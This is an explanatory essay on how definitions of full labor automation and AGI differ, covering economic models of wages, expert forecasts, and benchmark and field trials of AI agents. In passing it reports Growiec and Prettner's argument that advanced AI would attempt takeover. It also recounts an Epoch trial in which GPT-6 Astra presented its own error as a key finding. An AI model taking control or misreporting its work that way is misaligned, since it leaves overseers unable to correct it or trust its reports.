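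Imas replies that his category is much broader than performers. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff, whose sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure doesn't show how many of these jobs depend on a preference for humans. Some parents who pay for a tutor may want a human, while others may want their child to learn algebra and have found nothing else that works as well. Only the first group would keep paying for a human tutor once a machine taught better. Trammell points out that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber.

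The two economists also predict different things. Imas accepts that labor's share of income may shrink, though he expects it to remain substantial. He mainly wants to know where people will work. Trammell's argument about new inventions is a good reason to doubt that human services will take most of the world's spending, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will employ many people, since a sector can employ half the population while receiving a small share of a very large total income.

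### Decisions are tasks too

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, the economist Jakub Growiec (2021) explains why the last human tasks matter. If machines take over only some steps of a complex task, demand for people rises in the remaining steps, and the shortage of people limits growth. If they take over every step, demand for people falls and that limit disappears.

Growiec applies this to decisions. "All tasks" includes managing companies, choosing strategies and governing countries, so machines that do all tasks also decide what companies and governments do. On this view, full automation implies AI takeover, so people who forecast full automation are also forecasting takeover, perhaps without noticing.

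Whether Growiec's conclusion follows depends on the definition. HLMI requires only that machines could do the work, so a machine that could govern better than any politician would count even if voters never let it govern. The survey's exclusion weakens the inference further, because being human may be part of what voters want from a president. The conclusion does follow if full automation means that machines actually do every task without exception, because then, more or less by definition, no human decides anything.

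Growiec must explain why people would let AI take over decisions once that is feasible. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that competition would force them to. A company may want to keep some discretion, but humans decide orders of magnitude more slowly than AI, so a rival that left everything to AI would outcompete it. Under the removal test, a company that kept its human managers would be past supremacy, because its output would rise if they left.

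### Would owners have to give up the final say?

Suppose a company's plan involves 100 decisions, each depending on the one before. AI needs a minute for each decision and a human director needs a day. If the director makes them all, the plan takes 100 days, while a rival run by AI finishes in under two hours. No company could survive such delays for long in a competitive market.

But the director could approve the plan once, let AI make the 100 decisions and look at the results a month later. The approval would take one day. Shareholders already work like this, since they rarely approve individual decisions but can replace the chief executive. Competition gives owners a strong reason to stop making decisions and a much weaker reason to give up the right to dismiss whoever makes them.

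A right to dismiss the AI may give a company's owner little control, though. An owner who can't follow what the AI is doing won't know when to use that right, and if every available AI would run the company in the same way, switching changes nothing. In some situations, even a short delay is fatal. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to let AI decide is perhaps strongest in the military, where an army that waits for a human general's approval could lose to one that doesn't.

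Governments can reduce the pressure within their own borders. If a law requires a human to approve every large merger, all domestic companies face the same delay, so none loses to another because of it. Companies abroad may not have to follow the law, so this works less well when there is more foreign competition.

The competitive argument is therefore convincing about day-to-day management but much less convincing about ultimate control. Growiec and Prettner also argue that advanced AI would attempt a takeover because of how developers currently build it. If they are right, takeover doesn't depend on competition, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "all tasks" either.

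### Hiring people who are worse at everything

Companies might still hire humans even if nobody preferred them and no law protected their jobs. Noah Smith's post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on the blog Noahpinion, gives an example. With a certain amount of computing power, AI can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth only $200. But AI could use the same computing power to do electrical engineering worth $2,000.

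Using the AI as a doctor would add $1,000 of medicine but lose $2,000 of engineering. Hiring the human doctor adds $200 of medicine without reducing the engineering, so it makes sense to hire her even though the AI is five times as good at medicine. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that people and machines each do the work for which they give up the least. It applies here because computing power is scarce and people can work without it.

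The same reasoning puts a ceiling on her wage. Matching her work takes only a fifth of the computing power, and that fifth could have earned $400 in engineering. Nobody would pay her more than this, because the AI would then be cheaper. In general,

highest possible wage = what the computing power earns in its best use / how many times better the AI is

Suppose the doctor needs $15 an hour to live. If companies build so many data centers that the computing power earns only $50 in its best use, her wage ceiling is 50 / 5 = $10. She also gets at most $10 if the computing power still earns $2,000 but better software makes the AI 200 times as good as she is. Comparative advantage still holds in both cases, and medicine may still be the best job she can get, but it pays less than she needs to live.

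Smith expects that plentiful AI would make society richer, that richer people would find ever more valuable uses for computing power, and that its price would therefore stay high. This is possible, but it is a prediction about demand, and comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee it. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food.

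### Horses, land and energy

Smith himself thinks the fate of horses is the most worrying objection. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed stables on expensive urban land and people to look after them. When motor vehicles arrived, that land and labor were worth more in other uses. We still keep some horses for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, but far fewer than before. No economic law guarantees enough jobs for all the people who want one.

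People and AI both need energy, and data centers and farms both need land. If AI's owners outbid everyone else for energy and land, food and heating become more expensive. The doctor could then struggle to live on the same pay, because what she needs to live would cost $40 instead of $15.

Barnett's argument depends on this kind of scarcity. The following version of his model has illustrative exponents, with T for technology, L for labor (human and AI), K for physical capital such as factories, and R for land:

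Y = T × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × R^0.1

A worker's wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor, which is proportional to T × L^(−0.4) × K^0.3 × R^0.1, where T is technology, L is labor, K is capital and R is land. If AI multiplies the labor supply by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If factories and other capital also grow 100-fold, wages still fall by 37%, because the amount of land stays fixed. Technology would then have to improve by about 58% to return wages to their original level.

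Technology might improve by far more than that, since AI would also do research. Barnett therefore thinks it plausible that wages would rise for many years after AGI. In the long run, he expects innovation to run into physical limits while land stays scarce. In January 2025, he guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

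### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in an economy where AI can do all work, including physical work, and computing power grows without limit. People and computers can both do any kind of work:

amount of work done = hours of human labor + computing power used / computing power needed to copy one hour

If copying an hour of customer support takes 10 units of computing power, for example, 50 units replace five hours.

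Restrepo says likely bottlenecks (tasks that can hold back growth) include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests this includes crafts, hospitality and customer support.

In the long run, computers do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, so people keep none of it to themselves the way the doctor kept medicine. The number of people is fixed in the model, so if only people did one kind of bottleneck work, that work would hold back the whole economy as everything else grew. The value of an extra hour of it would keep rising until the work was worth automating, whatever the finite cost.

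The result is simplest if all work is a bottleneck. Let Q be the economy's computing power, C the computing power needed to copy everything that people do, and A the output from one unit of computing power. Then

Y = A × (Q + C)

Human labor now only adds to the stock of computing power. A person whose hour of work would take 30 units to copy earns 30 × A for that hour, because that is what the economy saves by employing them. If a unit produces $1, the wage is $30 an hour. The same calculation set a ceiling on the doctor's wage, but here it gives the wage itself.

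In this model, labor's share of income is C / (Q + C), which goes to zero as computing power grows. It equals the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working, which is what the removal test measures. An economy in which labor earns 5% of income would therefore lose 5% of its output without people, even if every adult has a job.

Restrepo equates a person with 10^15 to 10^18 computing operations per second, so ten billion people amount to between 10^25 and 10^28. He puts the economy's computing capacity at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. By these rough figures, computing power would have to grow between 10,000-fold and 10-million-fold before labor's share fell to a half. If it doubled every year, that would take 13 to 23 years, and reaching 1% would take about seven more. The decline could be much quicker if AI needs less computing power than a brain to do the same job,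 which seems likely for a lot of office work.

Supplementary work may stay with people because, if many of them want to do it, their wages are so low that nobody would use computing power to replace them. The internet provider's agents could keep their jobs permanently at those low wages.

Restrepo is nevertheless optimistic about total wages. He argues that they can't fall below their level before AGI, although the wages of particular groups can. If total wages did fall that far, a group of workers could earn more by running an economy without AI, as people did before. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the economy also depends on other scarce resources, because the group would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. He and Barnett assume AI with much the same abilities, but they reach different conclusions about wages, largely because of land.

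### Good wages until the last task

Wages may give little warning of full automation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a case in which AI can do some essential tasks but not others, so workers move to the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. Restrepo's model has a similar pattern when computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms. People who do the last task AI hasn't learned earn a premium, and their wages drop suddenly when AI learns it.

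High wages in 2035 would therefore not show that full replacement is decades away. They might be high because AI has taken over nearly all the work that people no longer do. They would be better evidence if they were high across many kinds of work, including work AI could already do.

### What economists expect by 2050

These models describe a distant limit. The best evidence of what experts expect over the next few decades comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. The table shows the economists' answers, including the share of American adults they expect to be working or looking for work in 2050. The figure for the moderate scenario comes from HCAMag's *A.I. could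 push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Average probability | Labor force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Better than humans at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% | 55.0% |

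Participation was 62.6% in January 2025. Part of the expected decline is unrelated to AI, since the population is aging and economists expect participation to fall even in the slow scenario. The slow and rapid scenarios differ by 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

A fall to 55% is surprisingly small for such capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, describes a rapid scenario in which AI can run a business as well as a competent CEO. The economists still expect more than half of adults to be in the labor force 20 years later. Many of them wrote that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. The economists also expect care and service jobs to grow from about 46% of the labor force to 57% in the rapid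 scenario. This fits Imas's prediction, although the AI experts expected only about 50%.

The economists were not confident in these forecasts. For the rapid scenario, the median economist's range was 45.5% to 61.0%, with a 10% chance that the result would be lower and a 10% chance that it would be higher. The final sample has only 69 economists, and people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey about AI may not be typical of the profession.

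The forecast doesn't contradict Restrepo, because "most" tasks is less than all of them and his model gives the economy unlimited time to adjust. Participation also doesn't measure how much people earn, and labor's share of income wasn't among the survey's four main outcomes, which were economic growth, productivity, participation and the wealth of the richest 10%. A fall in participation doesn't have to mean that machines pushed people out, since some people might choose to stop working because they own shares in AI companies.

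Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even if everyone agreed on when such AI would arrive, most of the disagreement about jobs would remain.

### Ability, employment and income

Replacement can therefore mean that machines can do the work, that people no longer have jobs, or that people no longer earn much of the economy's income. The arguments above lead to different combinations of these three.

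| Outcome | What machines can do | People in paid work | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's long run | All work | Possibly almost everyone | Near zero |
| Human services dominate spending | Everything except being human | Most people | High |
| A few star performers earn nearly all wages | Everything except being human | Few | Could be substantial |
| Wages fall below the cost of living and people quit | All work | Few or none | Near zero |

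In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a "softer" full automation in which people keep jobs that make up a shrinking share of the economy. Replacement would look nearly complete in national income but would not appear in a count of jobs. The difference matters politically because workers whose strike would cut economic output by 1% have far less bargaining power than workers who could halt the economy.

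The ordering rule for forecasts applies to only two of the three measures. If nobody has paid work, labor's share of income is zero, so a forecaster's median date for the end of paid work can't be earlier than their median date for labor's share falling below 1%. The ability measure has no fixed place in the order, because adoption can come before or after feasibility.

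## How present systems do on these definitions

Employment is easier to check than ability or income, because governments have recorded people's occupations for generations. The economist James Bessen used the US census to identify which occupations automation had eliminated. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports that of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, automation has eliminated only one, elevator operator. Fox News reports that another 32 disappeared because demand for them fell, as it did for boardinghouse keepers, and five, including telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete.

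The elevator operator is the clearest case so far of machines replacing a whole occupation, although passengers now do a little of the work by pressing a button. According to an NPR report cited by Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took another 50 years to feel comfortable in one. A definition based on feasibility could therefore date the replacement to around 1900, and one based on adoption to half a century later.

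Bessen's count includes only occupations that machines fully replaced, so it misses those they mostly replaced, such as local telephone operators. In 1920 AT&T was the largest US employer, with roughly 1% of the workforce, and its operators connected calls by hand. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* describes how machines then took over most of the local operators' work. The count also ends before capable language models existed, and each machine it covers could do only a narrow range of tasks. Bessen's results are a good reason to expect occupations to shrink long before they vanish, but weak evidence that AI can't eliminate them.

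### Driverless taxis with remote helpers

Driverless taxis such as Waymo's carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a car can't handle a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash, a person in an office can look through its cameras and advise it. Whether AI has replaced the driver depends on whether the definition allows this kind of human help.

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless taxis on the road and 20 helpers on duty. An ordinary fleet would need 1,000 drivers, so the company has cut its driving labor by 98%, which many people would call "virtually all" of it. But the taxis would not meet FAOL, which requires machines to do the whole job unaided.

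The removal test gives an even worse result. Suppose each car needs help once every four hours on average, at random times, and stays where it is until help comes. If the helpers stop work at noon, about 37% of the cars are still moving at four o'clock and 5% at midnight. The helpers are 2% of the old workforce, yet without them the fleet loses nearly all its output within a day. The company could program the cars to proceed on a best guess instead of waiting, which would keep more of them moving but probably cause more accidents.

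Passengers can't see how much human help a driverless taxi gets, so the number of empty driver's seats is a poor measure of replacement. The hours of human help a fleet needs per thousand hours of driving are a better measure, but they still leave out the rest of a taxi driver's job, such as lifting suitcases, helping a frail passenger to the door and cleaning the back seat. Depot staff now do some of this work, and some of it no longer gets done.

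Drivers still work across the taxi sector. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports a warning from the ride-hailing company Uber that driverless taxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", which is a much weaker prediction than the end of the occupation.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that driving is highly exposed to robots that are already available. It also finds that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, but mostly in limited settings, and that they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Today's robots therefore do not meet the cost requirement of HLMI and FAOL, even for physical tasks they can perform. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. It could rise much faster if production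 surges or AI starts to design the robots.

### Call centers

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the earlier example, the internet provider's desk shrank by 74% when AI took over 95% of its queries. Call centers worldwide have shrunk much less, so customer support is far from full replacement by any measure of employment.

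The figure doesn't measure how many jobs AI has taken. Employment may have fallen partly because companies cut costs or customers moved to apps that need no AI. The figure could also understate AI's effect. If employment would have kept growing by 3% a year without AI, it would have been about 9% above the 2023 peak by October 2026, and the shortfall would be 13%. If cheaper support leads companies to offer more of it, AI could handle most of the world's calls while the number of human agents stays the same.

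A count of workers can also mislead in freelance work, because the number of freelancers might hardly change while machines took over much of what they used to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services as AI use grows, and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills. Projects related to AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies profit if AI and freelancers work well together, but the finding is plausible, since people who lose one kind of project will look for another.

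### Freelance projects that a client would accept

Employment figures are weak evidence of what AI can do, so researchers also test it directly on paid work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test made from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork. For one project, a freelancer arranged "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. For another, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and animating their features. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

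The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the test came out, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and its Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed every ungraded project, it would still have scored 14.6%.

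The test conditions also became more generous. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticized its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software, so better models probably explain most of the rise.

The best models of December 2026 would probably do better than Fable 5 did. The Center for AI Safety considers operating software through its screens one of agents' weakest skills, and agents have been improving at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

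Failed attempts matter for definitions that limit cost. If a client spent the full $150 on every project and Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost 150 / 0.158 ≈ $950, while freelancers charged about $600 on average. The AI's cost would be within LEAP's limit but not HLMI's. AI would become cheaper than people on average once it succeeded at more than a quarter of the projects. A client who knew in advance which projects the AI could do would already save money. These figures leave out the cost of checking the work, which can be considerable.

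In one project, GPT-5.5 had to draw a floor plan and produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. A judge that can't operate the design software well has trouble detecting errors in the model behind a picture. Anyone who relies on AI to check AI's work may therefore overestimate how many people AI has replaced.

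The index excludes physical work, projects that need direct contact with the client, and projects that take a long time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Scale Labs gives customer service as an example of excluded work, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI could run the internet provider's support desk. On the other hand, the index includes a lot of design, video and audio because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result, and AI may well be better at the writing and analysis that fill many office jobs than at these.

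### Why one test gives 74% and another 4%

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on that kind of office work. Experts devised its 1,320 tasks for the test, covering 44 occupations. In a typical task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote for a customer. Professionals take an average of seven hours per task. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

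*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the best AI won or tied against professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks, while no AI tested completed more than 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, the AI won on 60% of tasks, tied on 14% and lost on 26%, so its work was better than the professionals' on average.

Brand and Burnham point to AI's general weakness at work with images, sound and video, and to the greater length of the freelance projects. A third test suggests that tidy instructions also help AI. The tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take experts only two hours, but the relevant files are hidden among duplicates and half-finished projects, and the top score was 30%. The disorganized files probably explain only part of that low score, since the test's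 makers also chose tasks that AI found hard.

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI everything it needs in one message. An office employee preparing a quote may first discover that the customer ordered the wrong product, or remember that the sales director promised a discount last month. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results.

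Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, also tries to cover a wide range of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes it and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET's list. The paper prefers to test the fields where the best AI matters most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice makes sense for comparing the best models, but full automation of labor includes the work of tax clerks and estate agents, so wide coverage is an advantage for judging replacement. The paper also notes that many tasks aren't worth the price of a top model. People may keep doing such tasks long after AI can do them.

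Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. Experienced workers evaluated the output over 60,000 times, judging whether it was usable without human correction. Usable work can be worse than what a good professional would produce, so this is a lower standard than GDPval's.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI's abilities mostly improve gradually across many kinds of task rather than jumping suddenly in a few. If this continues, AI will do a growing share of the work in most desk jobs for years before it can do all of any one job. Someone who waits for the first office occupation to disappear may then get little warning before many others follow. The study covers only text, however, and desk jobs also include meetings, phone calls and other work not done in text.

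### Epoch AI's own work

A test maker can avoid some of these problems by drawing tasks from its own work, because it knows what it would accept from its staff. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a first attempt, in which a researcher tried to hand his job over to AI agents, which failed every task.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger trial that followed in October. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. The models each got their own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, without human help.

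The work of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why 65% is still a failure. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who understood the experiment would have had to find the mistake and rerun the experiment, and might have saved little time by using AI.

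In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these newer models averaged 82% and 65%, respectively, but none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so whether a model matches humans depends partly on which human it is compared with. The models also tended to stop at their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

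An AI can score 82% on average and still pass no tasks. Suppose each task has 20 requirements, and the AI has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would then meet all 20 on only 2% of tasks (0.82^20), so over 11 tasks it would most likely pass none. If the chance rose to 97%, it would pass 54% of tasks. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how AI could go from failing nearly every task to passing most of them without a dramatic improvement in the quality of its work.

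The zero is also partly a result of how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps dropping tasks that AI has learned, AI will keep failing the rest until hardly any are left. The trial is also harder than a job in one respect, because the models had to get everything right without feedback, while a new employee who drafts a cluttered chart gets comments from a colleague and improves it.

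### What the scores imply for the definitions

LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, which surely includes video editing and 3D design. AI's results on freelance projects suggest that it falls short in these occupations, and failing in even one is enough to miss such a definition. Success on a sample of tasks, however, wouldn't prove that AI can do every occupation.

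AI may be closer to completing the 90% of tasks that LEAP requires than its 15.8% completion rate on projects suggests, because a project contains many tasks and one bad part can spoil the whole. If every project had ten equally hard, independent tasks, an AI that completed 15.8% of projects would be completing about 83% of tasks, and one that completed 90% of tasks would complete only about 35% of projects. But to meet LEAP's definition, AI would also have to beat better professionals than the freelancers in the index, and no test has covered every occupation.

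TED-AI sets a higher bar, and Epoch AI's trial is good evidence that AI has not reached it. Much of research is designing informative experiments and interpreting their results, and the models did badly at both by the standard of ordinary employees.

AI has beaten professionals on most of GDPval's tasks, but this does not show that it meets even the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at only "most" economically valuable work. GDPval covers digital work in 44 occupations, while the charter does not exclude cooking, nursing or construction. Even in desk jobs, beating professionals on most one-day assignments does not show that AI can do most of the work. AI is much closer to meeting a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses such a definition and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, while noting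 that the definition excludes most actual jobs.

HLMI and FAOL are harder to rule out with a test, because they depend on whether machines could be built to do the work, not on whether any product on sale can do it. A model that fails a project at $150 might succeed with a larger budget or better software around it. But companies would have enormous incentives to build machines that did every job better and more cheaply than people, so the absence of such machines is fairly strong evidence that nobody can build them.

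### A shop with an AI manager

In all these tests, the AI's responsibility ends when it hands in its work, whereas a manager has to live with earlier decisions, such as having to sell what she ordered last month. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, to see how an AI would handle this. SFist (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave a credit card to Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit.

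Luna, the AI that runs a store in San Francisco, is in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna interviewed and hired them, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with no sign outside and no price tags, which stocks two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles.

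Luna, the AI manager of Andon's San Francisco shop, predicted a profit within three months. Andon's founders thought this unlikely but were optimistic because they expect AI models to improve a lot, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) summarizes a company blog post that presents the shop as a controlled experiment in giving AI responsibility for a whole business. By August, the shop had made significant losses and Luna had fired an employee for repeated lateness, according to the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026).

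The shop as a whole has not reached adequacy, because without its attendants nobody would stock the shelves. The manager's job is a closer case, because Luna does most of what a shop manager does. In terms of adoption, AI has largely replaced the manager, however well it does the job. But the shop can stay open at a loss only while Andon pays for it. The founders also chose the business's goal and can dismiss Luna whenever they like, while Luna can't dismiss them.

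The losses are weak evidence that AI is worse than people at running a shop. Many new shops lose money in their first months whoever manages them, and Andon has no human-run shop to compare with this one. Luna also started on a model well behind the best of December 2026. Still, Andon's earlier projects give some reason to doubt that the losses were only bad luck. In one, people quickly manipulated an AI that ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Andon could measure how much of the loss is due to Luna by giving a human manager another $100,000 and a similar shop nearby, then comparing the two shops after a year.

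## Forecasts drawn from what a definition requires

Tests of present systems show which definitions AI fails to meet, but not when it will meet them. One way to forecast a date is to work out what must happen before a definition is met, then estimate how likely that is by a given year. The forecast can depend as much on the definition's wording as on facts about AI.

### The slowest task

If a definition requires AI to do every task, the forecast date for meeting it can't be earlier than the date for the slowest task. A forecaster whose median date for replacing surgeons is 2070 therefore can't consistently give an earlier median date for full automation of labor, even if they expect AI to master everything else sooner.

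With many tasks, the date for all of them can be much later than the date for any one. Suppose the economy consists of 1,000 tasks, and each has a 99% chance of being automatable by 2035. If the tasks are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another no more likely, the chance that AI can do all of them by then is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%.

If AI will master either all of the tasks or none of them, the chance of full automation is 99%. Two people could therefore agree on the chance for each task and still disagree completely about the chance of full automation.

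They would hardly disagree if the definition required only 90% of the tasks. If the tasks are independent, AI will most likely be able to do about 990 of them, and fewer than 900 is practically impossible. If AI will be able to do either all of the tasks or none, the chance of meeting the definition is again 99%.

Neither assumption is realistic. If someone splits each task into ten smaller ones and gives each of those a 99% chance, the result of the calculation that assumes independence drops from 0.004% to practically zero, although neither AI nor the work has changed. The parts of a job need many of the same skills, so they can't be independent. But computers beat every human at chess long before any robot could fold laundry, so AI doesn't master all tasks at the same time.

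Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that by 2035 AI will be able to learn almost any work as well as people can. There might still be a small, independent chance that AI can't do a given task, for example because nobody ever recorded how to do it. If that chance is one in 10,000 for each task, the probability that AI can do all 1,000 tasks is 0.8 × 0.9999^1000 = 72%. If it is one in 1,000, the probability is 29%. Forecasters who use the word "every" therefore need a view on both whether one general ability lets AI do nearly all work and how many exceptions remain.

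In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) observed that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, tended to produce models good at the tasks they had practiced and much worse at others. They attributed this to a lack of varied practice, and expected richer training environments to produce general ability and eventually AI that learns on the job. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. If they are right, AI's success or failure at one task will increasingly match its success or failure at others as training improves.

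Ryan Greenblatt expects more exceptions. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he predicts "last mile" problems, a long tail of especially hard-to-train skills that AI doesn't need for most moderately long tasks but does need for full automation. He also thinks AI will help researchers close this gap faster than they otherwise would. Mertens and colleagues found gradual improvement across many kinds of task, which fits a shared general ability better than 1,000 separate ones but doesn't show how long the last few exceptions will take.

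### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can also list everything that must happen before AI meets a definition, estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's definition of AGI was, roughly, AI that can do almost any valuable work for no more than a person would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and stress that neither superhuman but expensive AI nor cheap AI with uneven abilities would qualify.

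They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
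| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The strict definition accounts for much of the low result. Without the steps on cost, robots, and chips and power, the estimates in the table give a 9% probability that AI would be able to learn nearly any job, at whatever price and scale. That is more than 20 times the probability under the strict definition.

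The number of steps also affects the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, and each step needs about a 93% chance for the overall chance to reach 50%. Low odds may be correct if all ten steps are necessary, but small underestimates at each step multiply into a large one.

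Critics objected that the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research goes extremely well. If it does, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 34% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 0.45%. But the actual chance that all five succeed is about 18% (0.3 × 0.9^5), because they tend to succeed together. Multiplying still gives the right answer if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The five probabilities would then be 34%, 74%, 88%, 90% and 90%.

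Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did take earlier successes into account. They assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip plants and power stations far faster than today, and would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. They also argued that an AI can't speed up building the chips it needs in order to exist, although weaker AI could help.

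However, their technical estimates of 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46% don't climb steadily like those in the example. This doesn't prove they made a mistake, since later steps may be harder, but they must have thought that success in software would leave most of the difficulty in hardware.

Another objection is that progress in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. One reader compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. This gives 3%, but the right answer is 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their steps were general enough to cover different routes. That is a good reply for the step about cost, because either better software or cheaper chips could bring the price down.

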